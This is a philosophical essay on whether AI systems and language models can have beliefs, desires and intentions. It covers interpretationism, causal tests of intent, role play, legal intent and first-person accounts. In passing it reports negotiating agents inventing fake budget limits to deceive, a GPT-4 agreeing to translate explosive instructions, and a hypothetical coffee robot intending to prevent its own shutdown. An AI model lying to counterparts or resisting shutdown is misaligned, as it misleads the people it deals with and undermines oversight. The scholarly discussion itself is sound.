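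Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition, that talk of wanting must add something to an account of the mechanism. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything common and unique to these episodes. They are all ways of getting food, so describing them by their aim adds information that the physiology doesn't provide. A thermostat has only one mechanism, and once we know how it works, talk of wanting adds nothing. Bennett's condition therefore gives interpretationists a principled reason to exclude the thermostat. It also seems to support attributing intentions to a language agent that looks at trains after an airline cancels its flight, since checking fares, rewriting a list and emailing a hotel have little in common except the trip. A critic could reply that these actions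 also come from one mechanism, because a language model only ever predicts the next token.

### What a description of the algorithm leaves out

List (2025) argued in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a low-level description of this kind can be complete and still fail to explain what a system does. Suppose a man raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. We could cite the exact state of his brain as the cause. But if a few neurons had fired differently and he had still intended to vote "yes", his arm would still have gone up. If he had not intended to, it would have stayed down. Whether his arm went up therefore depended on his intention, and not on much of the detail in his exact brain state.

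List applies the same test to machines. He asks whether a system's actions vary with its high-level states, such as its goals and its representations of the world, or only with details of the algorithm. If the language agent's internal numbers had been slightly different, it would presumably have looked at trains anyway, as long as it still represented the flight as cancelled and the trip as unfinished. A record of every multiplication in the computer wouldn't show this. It also wouldn't explain why the agent looked at trains instead of giving up, which is the kind of comparison people usually want explained.

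Unlike Dennett, List treats our need to explain a system by its beliefs and goals as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. List's view is easier to accept than Dennett's because a system's intentions don't depend on anyone's interest in interpreting it. It also means that an interpreter can be wrong about a system whose behaviour fits the explanation perfectly.

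Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, reached a similar conclusion about dismissing language models as "just" predicting text. Nearly any system that processes information can be correctly described by what it achieves, what procedure it follows or what it is made of. If a description of the procedure ruled out a mind, a complete neuroscience would rule out human minds too.

These arguments refute the claim that running an algorithm rules out having intentions, but they don't show that the right high-level description of a given machine is psychological. Programmers also need high-level descriptions of a spreadsheet, such as "it recalculates the totals when a cell changes", which don't mention wanting or believing. Whether a language model's behaviour needs to be described in terms of beliefs and goals, or just at some level above arithmetic, depends on what the behaviour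 is like.

### Belief, desire and intention in language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) asked whether language models have internal states that represent the world and, separately, whether they have stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two.

They are confident about representation. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or an image of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.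 The model played those games just as well as the others, even though it could not have memorised positions that were missing from its training data.

A model can represent a board without wanting to win the game. Interpretationists define beliefs and desires in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, a model whose behaviour was too disorganised to fit any such pair of beliefs and desires would have neither, even if it represented the board accurately.

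A language model on its own can only produce text, which is one reason to doubt that it has intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models now control robot arms, and that we would not deny beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing. They also cite experiments with bargaining games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. GPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder when it had already played the proposer, so its behaviour in one role affected its behaviour in the other.

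Coding agents provide more striking evidence. They break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. An interpretationist can naturally describe an agent as believing that a test is failing, wanting to meet the user's specification and intending to rewrite a function. Goldstein and Levinstein find several complications. Users set the agent's goals, although Dennett would add that evolution set ours. Many agents start each session afresh, so they have no lasting stock of beliefs, though this applies less to agents with a stored memory. An agent's behaviour also reflects its original training, its later fine-tuning, its operator's instructions and its user's request all at once, with no obvious order of priority, so it may have a patchwork of tendencies instead of a set of desires.

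Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act. They also think the question will be easier to settle for *representationalists*, who identify beliefs and desires with inner states that play the right causal role. Philosophers usually regard interpretationism as the more generous view, since it ignores what a system is made of. But researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, while its behaviour looks unstable.

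### A causal test for what an agent intends

Even if we accept that a system has intentions, we need a way to tell which results of its behaviour it intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, proposed a definition that researchers can test. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The definition covers the aim with which an agent acts but not plans for the future.

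Alice waters her plants. Suppose that their growth is worth 10 to her, the effort of watering is worth −2, and getting her boots wet is worth −1. Watering is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| What doing nothing is guaranteed to cause | Value of doing nothing | At least as good as watering (7)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The plants grow | 10 | Yes |
| Her boots get wet | −1 | No |
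| Both | 9 | Yes |

Alice intends the plants to grow, because she would do better to stay indoors if they were certain to grow anyway. Her wet boots are a side effect, since she would still have reason to water the plants if her boots were certain to get wet. In the last row, guaranteeing both growth and wet boots also makes doing nothing good enough, but guaranteeing growth alone is sufficient. Ward and colleagues therefore add the condition that every outcome in the set must be needed to make doing nothing good enough.

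They consider sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives money to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax. Each benefit is worth 5 to her and the money is worth 7, so she would not give for one benefit alone. Giving is worth 15 − 7 = 8. If she were guaranteed one benefit without giving, she would have 5, so she would still give. If she were guaranteed any two, she would have 10, so she would keep the money. She intends all three benefits because each belongs to a pair that would be enough to make her keep the money, and neither benefit in the pair would be enough alone. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, because adding it to a set never changes whether she would give.

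The definition also covers the means to a goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and must first get beans, work the espresso machine and keep anyone from switching the robot off. Under the definition, the robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen anyway. This matches Bratman's view that a person who intends an end must also intend the necessary means.

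This definition works less well for Davidson's example of Larry, who has two good reasons to visit Gus, a haircut and a cream soda, but goes only for the haircut. Suppose the haircut is worth 10 to him, the soda 5 and the trip itself −3, so going is worth 12. If he were guaranteed the haircut at home, staying would be worth only 10, so he would still do better to go. Staying would be good enough only if both were guaranteed, so the definition counts him as intending both. Ward and colleagues could reply that if he would have made the trip for the soda, he did not really go only for the haircut. But Davidson's point was that someone can have a sufficient reason for doing something and not act on it. A definition based on how much each outcome is worth to the agent cannot represent this.

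### The formal version

Ward and colleagues state the definition in a *structural causal influence model*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which affect which. Some variables are decisions, some are matters of chance, and some are utilities, which measure how good the result is for the agent. For each variable other than a decision, a rule determines its value from the variables whose arrows point to it. A *setting*, *e*, specifies all the outside factors, such as the weather, and the model gives each setting a probability. A *policy*, π, is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes.

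An agent following π intentionally causes a set of outcomes *O* in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. *O* is part or all of some set of outcomes *Y*. Each outcome in *Y* is paired with a set of settings, and *e* is among the settings for every outcome in *O*. Call these sets of settings, taken together, *W*.
2. The agent could have followed another policy, π′, for which

   *E*(*U* under π) ≤ *E*(*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* at the values it has under π),

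   where *E* is the expected value and *U* is the agent's total utility.
3. No smaller *Y* or *W* would satisfy the inequality.

In the simple case, π is watering, π′ is doing nothing and *Y* contains only growth, so the inequality is 7 ≤ 10. The settings matter when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the chance of rain is one half, rain makes the plants grow whatever Alice does, and she must decide before she knows whether it will rain. Doing nothing is now worth 5 on average, and watering is still worth 7. If we guarantee growth only in dry weather, the value of doing nothing rises to 10. Guaranteeing growth in the rain as well doesn't raise it further, so the third condition removes the rainy setting from *W*. If it rains, Alice gets the growth she wanted but has not intentionally caused it.

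An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner has trouble with such cases. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and scores points for the time people spend watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its best possible score. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep, although it has no influence over that. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends only the watching that it brings about. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

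The phrase "in its own model" is essential. In one example, Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he does not intend this death even though he wanted his uncle dead.

Researchers can rarely inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition. They guarantee an outcome whatever the system does, and watch whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change would have had that effect, the system behaviourally intended the outcome. The two versions agree exactly when the system chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment, and follows its original policy over an alternative only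 when it strictly gains by it. No real system quite meets these conditions. A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, since it leaves the boiler off if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that this version covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. We can therefore use the test to identify what an agent intends, but we need other grounds for deciding whether a system is an agent.

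### Tests on trained agents and language models

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin, although its training had rewarded collecting coins. Another agent, trained with the coin in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was nearby, so it did intend to get it. They could not check every combination of outcomes, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Even so, the definition is useful here, because both agents behave the same way on the original levels and it takes an intervention, such as moving the coin, to find out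 that they were pursuing different things.

Ward and colleagues then tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get him medical attention. In another test, they told the model to make a user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when he mentioned an apple instead.

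In another case that went wrong, GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. On a simple reading, GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because it refused once his knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or naming it may have shifted the model from trying to be helpful to trying to avoid harm.

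Both explanations point to the same weakness, which is that adding a sentence to a prompt can inform a model, remind it of something and change its priorities all at once, whereas moving a coin changes only one thing about a game. One control would be to have the user say that he does *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 also refused then, the name of the explosive was responsible, not the guaranteed outcome. Without such controls, a handful of exchanges with one model can illustrate the definition but can't establish what the model intended.

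Two later experiments used obstacles instead of guarantees. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay report that they asked an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system, then obstructed it with missing software, blocked files and damaged settings. In fifty trials, the agent never replaced its goal with an easier one, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often with all the obstacles present than with only a few, apparently because facing them all led it to abandon its approach and try something new, such as another programming language. When it gave up, it named the obstacle that had stopped it. This behaviour resembles the policy that Rao and Georgeff called single-minded commitment.

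In the other experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. To get better terms, they invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions.

In these results, the agents pass McDougall's test of striving harder against an obstacle, and do so much more flexibly than a thermostat. But an instruction normally stays in a language agent's input while it works, so keeping to the goal may require little more than rereading it. An AI coding agent also ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human guidance. Researchers could learn more by combining the two methods. They could tell the agent halfway through that a colleague had already built the server, and see whether it stopped.

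### Answers that change with the prompt

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, and others have pointed out that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a language model says. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a model recommends one policy, then the opposite policy when the question is rephrased, no single goal seems to explain both answers. The causal test also becomes less reliable, because a model that reacts to irrelevant wording will appear to intend whatever outcome the wording mentioned.

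Some of this variation is harmless. A model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next is doing what its users asked, and a person would do the same. The variation is damaging when the new wording gives the model no reason to act differently.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent that plays chess has no interest in poetry. This fits the way people use these systems, but it needs a limit. If an interpreter may posit a new agent whenever the behaviour stops making sense, any behaviour will count as coherent. The other reply is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. This reply risks explaining too much, since almost anything a chatbot says could count as an attempt to please.

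Either reply could be tested if it made predictions in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein propose varying the prompts in strategic games to see whether a model keeps the same plans. An agent that existed for only one conversation should at least pursue the same goal throughout it, even if someone reworded the rules or interrupted the game, and doing so would be enough for it to have a short-lived intention.

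### Role play

Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then talk about the character's beliefs and goals, as we do with Hamlet's, without assuming that anything really has them. This seems exactly right for a case Shevlin discusses, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so nothing it could do would have counted as carrying out the plan.

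Shanahan and colleagues offered role play mainly as a useful way of talking. Shevlin considers a stronger claim, that models only play roles and have no mental states. His main objection is that role play normally needs a player. We can predict how an angry character will behave because an actor, who has real intentions, is portraying anger. If nobody is behind the chatbot's character, we need another explanation for why it is predictable.

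The obvious candidate is training on human writing. Shevlin compares this with a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only part of it. The result can make sense even though nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another. He doesn't think it suits current assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents.

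He therefore proposes that language models may be *minimal cognitive agents*, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He treats belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states and how much feeling it involves. Human beliefs vary in these ways too. A religious conviction is unlike a belief about where one's glasses are, and people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative but often fail to draw the obvious consequences. A language model's states would score low on feeling and permanence, but they would still differ from those of a chess program, which can apply its "beliefs" only to chess.

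The proposal is conditional, since Shevlin sets aside both consciousness and the question of what gives mental states their content, but it suggests a way to tell a part from a real aim. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't kill anyone, and the character's murderous intentions don't guide what the actor does offstage. A language agent playing a travel assistant buys a real ticket, and it looks for another when the airline cancels the flight. Interpretationists have good reason to say that the agent's intention to book the trip is real, while the blue blazer belonged only to the character. A model's statements about what it likes and dislikes fall between these cases, and only experiments can show whether they affect what it does.

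### The demand for coherence

Interpretationists can find intentions only in coherent behaviour. Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), argues that every purely behavioural account of agency requires this coherence. His example is a man at a buffet who wants to eat a great deal and also wants his friends to think well of him. The man has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way. If he keeps switching between them, each action will undo what the previous one achieved.

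On a realist account, by contrast, a system could have detailed internal representations of both goals and be good at working out how to achieve each, yet constantly undermine itself. Shea thinks realists should add coherence as a further dimension of agency, because the more sophisticated a system's ways of pursuing goals become, the more chances it has to act against itself and the more it needs some way to coordinate its goals.

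This partly supports the behavioural view, because it suggests that the interpretationists' demand reflects something agents really need. It also raises a problem, since people are often incoherent and we don't usually conclude that they have no goals. Stephen Stich made a similar objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), arguing that Dennett's method relies on an ideal of rationality that real people don't meet. A shop assistant who gets a subtraction wrong and hands over too much change plainly has beliefs about money, but not the ones an ideally rational person would have. Interpretationists can allow for some mistakes in otherwise sensible behaviour, but they find it much harder to describe someone whose aims are real and badly organised.

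Bratman holds that a man who intends to spend all of August in two different countries has made a mistake, whereas an interpretationist would say that a system that seemed to make enough mistakes of this kind was not an agent at all. The issue rarely arises with people, but it might with language models, and looking inside the model could then help. If researchers found two stable goals that alternately controlled its behaviour, it would be more accurate to say that the model had conflicting aims than that it had none.

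### Intent as a status that courts assign

Courts have to decide what people intended without seeing into their minds. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law is a status courts assign for practical purposes, such as enforcing agreements or allocating blame, and has never been simply a report of someone's inner state. On this view, a court can decide whether to treat a machine's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

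Contract law fits this account best. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" when no human reviews the deal. The decision to use the software supplies the required intent. Courts go further with companies, which have no minds of their own, by attributing an employee's intent to the company or combining what several employees knew.

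Criminal law fits this view less well. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that theft of government property requires criminal intent, which juries ordinarily infer from the circumstances. But inferring a state of mind from behaviour is different from treating the state of mind as nothing more than the behaviour. Morissette had taken old bomb casings from a firing range and said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not been allowed to consider whether he really believed this. The ruling is closer to List's position, that behaviour is evidence of intention, than to Dennett's.

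Gervais and Nay would not find machines guilty. Punishment, they argue, makes sense only for something that can deserve blame, and AI systems don't qualify. They would instead ask whether people were reckless in releasing a system they knew might cause serious harm. In civil cases, they would generally hold a company to the terms its software agreed to, even terms that nobody there had foreseen. If a negotiating agent invents a budget limit to get a lower price, the company that authorised it to negotiate should be held responsible for the lie.

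## The view that intending requires a first-person perspective

An interpretationist judges a system from the outside, by asking which beliefs and aims best explain what it does. Writing about people, Castañeda thought that intending also depends on how the agent thinks of herself, and Anscombe thought that it depends on how she knows what she is doing. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) applied Castañeda's idea to machines and argued that they cannot act.

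### Baker's argument

Baker's argument has three premises:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Anything that forms intentions must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents. Berkich (2018) pointed out in *Machine Intentions* that Baker wanted to prove more than this, because "can't act" means that machines never could act. Her third premise must therefore be that machines *necessarily* lack a first-person perspective, and her reasons for it must cover machines that nobody has built yet.

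She took the first premise to be true by definition, since she used "agent" to mean something that can form intentions. Such an agent doesn't have to put its intentions into words. For example, someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without telling herself so.

The second premise comes from Castañeda, who held that to intend to do A is to be disposed to think "I shall do A" *endorsingly*, which means adopting the thought as a resolution and not just considering it. He called the content of such a thought a practition, to distinguish it from a proposition. A student who thinks "I am going to fall asleep in this lecture" may only be predicting what will happen to him. But if he thinks "I shall sit by the door", he links himself to an action in a way that tends to make him do it. Baker stressed that this is an intention only if he thinks of himself in the first person, and that it isn't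 enough to link sitting by the door with somebody who happens to be him.

Baker argued that even intentions that seem to be only about other people are partly about the person who has them. If Jake intends Dan to go home, then, to the extent that this is an intention at all, Jake intends to do something himself that will lead to Dan's going, such as telling him to go. She added that every intention rests on further first-person beliefs. To intend to make the world safe for democracy, Woodrow Wilson had to believe that he himself could influence other nations, and he could not believe that his own future was fixed regardless of what he intended.

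### Why "I" is not short for a name

Baker's argument fails if "I" is only a convenient substitute for the thinker's name or for some description of him. Her story of J. Johnson is meant to rule this out. Kidnappers hit Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, on the head and leave him in Vermont with no memory of his life. He finds work on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that mismanagement has ruined Johnson's businesses. He believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Since he can hold either belief without the other, they can't be the same belief. The same thing can happen with a description. Oedipus ordered a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he himself was the killer.

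The difference affects how people act. Suppose the newspaper also reports that the kidnappers have returned to Vermont to find J. Johnson. The farmhand may feel sorry for Johnson, but he will keep feeding the sheep until he realises that he is Johnson.

Baker allowed, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in the weak sense of internal states with propositional content. She denied that anything true of a computer requires the distinction in the Johnson story. A computer can print "I am in state S", and its "I" refers to the computer, but the "me" on a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me" refers to the bottle in much the same way. She thought a machine's "I" was just another name for the machine. Similarly, there is no difference between a refrigerator defrosting itself and a refrigerator defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

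Baker's evidence was a kind of mistake that people cannot make. Smith may say "I have heartburn" when she is having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about *whose* chest it is. Baker then described a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q gets everything right when the questions call for names, but whenever a question calls for the word "I", it answers as if it were R. She concluded that computers can make an error of reference that is impossible from the first-person perspective.

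But Q is a badly built machine. It shows that producing the word "I" doesn't prove a first-person perspective, which is important for judging chatbots, but it doesn't show that every machine must lack one. We can also easily describe a computer in Johnson's position. Imagine a software agent that reads a notice that the program on server 14 will shut down at noon. The agent is that program, but it doesn't have this information, so it carries on working. When it finds out which server it is running on, it saves its files. It already believed that the program on server 14 would shut down, so that belief can't explain the change. The natural explanation is that it now believes that *it itself* will shut down, which is the kind of description Baker thought we would never need for a computer.

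She could answer that the agent has only linked one label, "server 14", to a second label that controls how it saves files. She would then have to explain what Johnson's "I" has that the second label lacks, and she can't get that from the lottery story.

### Whether anyone could program it

Baker gave two reasons for thinking that nobody could write a program that produces a first-person perspective. First, a program needs input in separate items, and she accepted Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the world people live in doesn't divide into independent facts, because what a fact means depends on the situation. Second, the program would need rules for getting from third-person information to first-person belief, and she argued that there are none. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he didn't conclude that he had killed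 Laius. More facts of this kind might have made him suspicious, but no rule fixes how many would be enough. He also couldn't have discovered this without already having some first-person beliefs. She reasoned that if there are no rules for adding to such beliefs, there can hardly be rules for acquiring the first one.

She also refused to specify a test that a machine could pass. Any non-circular test would have to describe the machine in third-person terms, and the Johnson case shows that such terms leave out the first-person perspective. She did not claim that we could never be justified in attributing a first-person perspective to a machine. This concession is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a conclusion about what is impossible.

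Berkich thinks her idea of programming was too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that came with notched plastic disks. Each disk made the car follow a different route, and the car could do only what someone had cut into the disk. Actual machines take in information through sensors, learn by trial and error, and run programs that other programs wrote or that developed through mutation and selection. Their programmers may not know what information the machines will end up using.

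A robot's camera shows a rock as two metres ahead and to the left. These positions are relative to the robot, so the input already has a point of view built in. Baker could reply that information from a sensor is still third-person, wherever it comes from, but that seems wrong about input like this. Berkich doesn't claim, however, that anyone knows how to program self-consciousness.

The argument from rules has a more basic problem. If Baker is right, people have no rule for reaching their first "I" thought either, yet nearly every child reaches it. A child's brain must therefore reach it without inferring "I" from facts about a particular child. The absence of a rule of inference doesn't show that a machine can't do the same, though perhaps it can't. Baker (2013) still held that the first-person perspective is an irreducible part of the world. Levine objects that models of the mind based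 on computation and representation can accommodate what Baker thought no naturalistic theory could explain.

### Acting without the thought "I shall"

Berkich's main reply rejects the second premise. Davidson's account requires only a desire and a belief that cause the action in the right way, so the agent doesn't have to endorse any thought about herself. Baker might say that the belief is already first-personal, since the agent has to believe that *she* will bring about the result. Berkich answers by distinguishing *de dicto* from *de re* beliefs. We identify a *de dicto* belief by the exact thought in the believer's mind, here "by doing this I will get that". A *de re* belief is about a particular thing, however the believer thinks of it. He argues that an agent needs only a *de re* belief about itself, which requires self-representation but not self-consciousness.

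Berkich's example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover then built a map, compared the slopes and obstacles on possible routes, and chose one. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention. He admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

A *de re* belief is not quite enough, though. The amnesiac farmhand may believe, of a man who is in fact himself, that he would be safer in Canada, and still not pack, because he doesn't connect that belief to his own actions. The rover has this connection, because the object whose position it updates on its map is the same one whose wheels it turns.

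Berkich also argues that Baker's requirement is too demanding for people. In Berkich's example, a caveman named Thog sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before he could climb, the tiger would probably catch him. As it stands, this objection is weak, because Castañeda required a disposition to have the thought, and Baker had said that nobody needs to put it into words. But the example does show how little Thog needs to know about himself. With the tiger in front of him and the tree beside him, he can climb without first working out which of the people present he is.

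Baker came to accept something close to this. In 1981 she had said that dogs and chimpanzees do things intentionally only in a reduced sense and are not full agents. She later distinguished two kinds of first-person perspective. A *robust* one is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. A *rudimentary* one, which human infants and higher mammals have, requires no concept of oneself. Berkich quotes her description of a dog's practical reasoning: "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog is at the centre of its world but doesn't need to understand that it is. Baker now counted such animals as *minimal* agents, and kept rational and moral agency for those who can reflect on what they do.

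In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Baker illustrated the robust perspective with her two-year-old niece, who caught a cousin emptying her toybox and shouted "Dammit, Donald, mine!" To think of the toys as hers, the girl needed a concept of herself and ordinary concepts such as *toy*. Baker argued that a child can have such ordinary concepts only by learning a public language from people who correct her mistakes, so nobody could acquire a robust perspective alone. Berkich complains that Baker never explained how a child gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one.

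The revision changes what an artificial agent would need. Baker thought that a person's body could be made of silicon if it supported the same activities, so material is no barrier. But in *What does it mean to be one of us?*, Baker (2008) described the rudimentary perspective as including sentience, along with intentionality and the ability to imitate. A robot that finds its way to a charger has much of the dog's practical reasoning, but if it feels nothing, it doesn't have the dog's perspective. Language models learned from an enormous quantity of public language, and people corrected them during training, so they have a good deal of what Baker thought the robust perspective depends on. But they may lack the rudimentary perspective, which children develop before the robust one.

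In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action needs first-person thought of any kind. They discuss François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot" and wants not to be. They think it can be enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if he ducks. On one model they offer, an agent has many third-person intentions and acts only on those that match something it can do.

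Cappelen and Dever's best case is a robot called Robbie. He has a map of the world with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth, and he appears on it as one object among many, labelled "R". His engineers give him target maps that show how things should be. When a book is on the floor and the target map has it on the table, his program finds the book, closes the distance between R and the book, and lifts it. The map doesn't indicate which object he is. Cappelen and Dever think this is action in the full sense, and that anyone who disagrees must say what is missing without assuming that agents need an "I". A critic might say that Robbie's agency is only derived from that of the engineers who chose his targets, but that objection isn't about the first-person perspective.

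The François example is less convincing than the Robbie one, because if François had lost his memory, he might hear that someone was about to shoot François and stay in his chair. Cappelen and Dever can concede this. Baker's view requires every possible agent to have first-person thoughts, so a single exception refutes it, even if human beings always need such thoughts. Cappelen and Dever also warn against assuming that an agent must represent whatever its success depends on. For example, a baseball player catching a fly ball runs so that a certain mathematical quantity stays constant, but he has no beliefs about that quantity.

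"R" may be more than just another label. If an engineer accidentally attached it to a second robot across the room, Robbie would work out the path from that robot to the book, turn his own wheels accordingly, and miss. The label works only when it marks the body that the program moves, which makes it look like a very simple "I". Cappelen and Dever reply that if a first-person belief is whatever kind of belief suffices for action, then action requires one by definition, which is uninformative. Robbie acts whether or not "R" counts as an "I". If the first-person requirement is weak enough for Thog and the dog to meet, a robot can meet much of it by tracking its own position and controlling its own movements. A stronger requirement, that an agent be able to think about itself as itself, is a condition on reflective agents and not on everything that acts.

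Baker's original conclusion was far stronger. She held that computers can't lie, make promises, ask questions or assert anything, because all of these require intentions. On that view, the negotiating agents that invented budget limits to get a better price did not lie. We could say instead that they lied much as a very young child might, making a false statement to achieve an aim but with little understanding of themselves as liars.

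### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's requirement concerns the knowledge that lets an agent answer the question "Why?" Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give the example of a man moving a pencil across a page. Asked why, he says he is drawing a robot, and asked why he is drawing a robot, he says he is expressing his enthusiasm for the way people and machines interact. Each answer places what he is doing within a larger purpose, and he can give it without studying his hand. The question doesn't apply if he says he didn't know he was moving the pencil. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, cites Anscombe's example of a man who didn't know he was sawing a plank and so was not sawing it intentionally.

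Two people in a bell tower show the difference between this knowledge and watching oneself. Ruth pulls a rope to call her family to dinner. Tom, in the dark, leans on another rope, hears a bell, and looks up. Anscombe imagined someone in Tom's position exclaiming, "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it!" In *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge*, Li (2026) describes how such a person would work this out: someone is ringing the bell, I am that person, so I am ringing the bell. Tom has to identify himself as the ringer, just as J. Johnson has to identify himself as the man in the newspaper, while Ruth knows that she is ringing the bell without having to identify anyone.

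Tom's knowledge comes from what is already happening, whereas Anscombe said that Ruth's kind of knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Aquinas. Newstead, following Richard Moran, takes her to mean a *formal* cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. Anscombe rejected the idea that the knowledge pushes Ruth's arm. The same pulls on the rope could be a call to dinner, a test of the rope or exercise. They are a call to dinner because of what Ruth understands herself to be doing and why. As with the shopper's list in Anscombe's earlier example, if Ruth pulls the wrong rope, her mistake is in what she does.

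Hanna Pickard suggested that people know what they are doing through a more ordinary source, the sense of their own bodies from the inside. Newstead objects that this sense comes too late and gives them the wrong information. Signals from the muscles take roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she lifts the chalk. People also know their actions in broad terms, so someone raising her arm knows that she is raising it but not which muscles she is contracting.

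Davidson's objection is harder to answer. He argued, as Ozaltun explains, that people can do something intentionally without believing that they are succeeding. His example was a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether the last sheet is taking the ink. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Joshua Shepherd and Carter have since offered a case that they think makes the point better, because it gives the agent proper control over what he does. These cases count against the claim that anyone who intentionally does A must know that he is doing A, but not against the weaker claim that he must know what he is trying to do. It is very hard to imagine the man intentionally making ten copies with no idea that he was trying to.

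People can also be wrong about their reasons. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose between identical goods largely based on their position, then said they had picked the better ones. Newstead replies that nobody needs to be infallible, and that a person who means to brush her teeth and does so usually knows what she is doing and why. This is fair, but it also means one mistaken explanation would not disqualify a machine.

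### Whether observation may help

Ruth is changing something outside her own head, and it is puzzling how she could know about that change without using her senses. Anscombe rejected the answer that Ruth knows her intention without observation and finds out by listening that the bell is ringing. That answer, she objected, makes the match between what people mean to do and what they do "just a grace of fate". She thought that, at least when things go well, what Ruth intentionally does *is* what happens in the tower.

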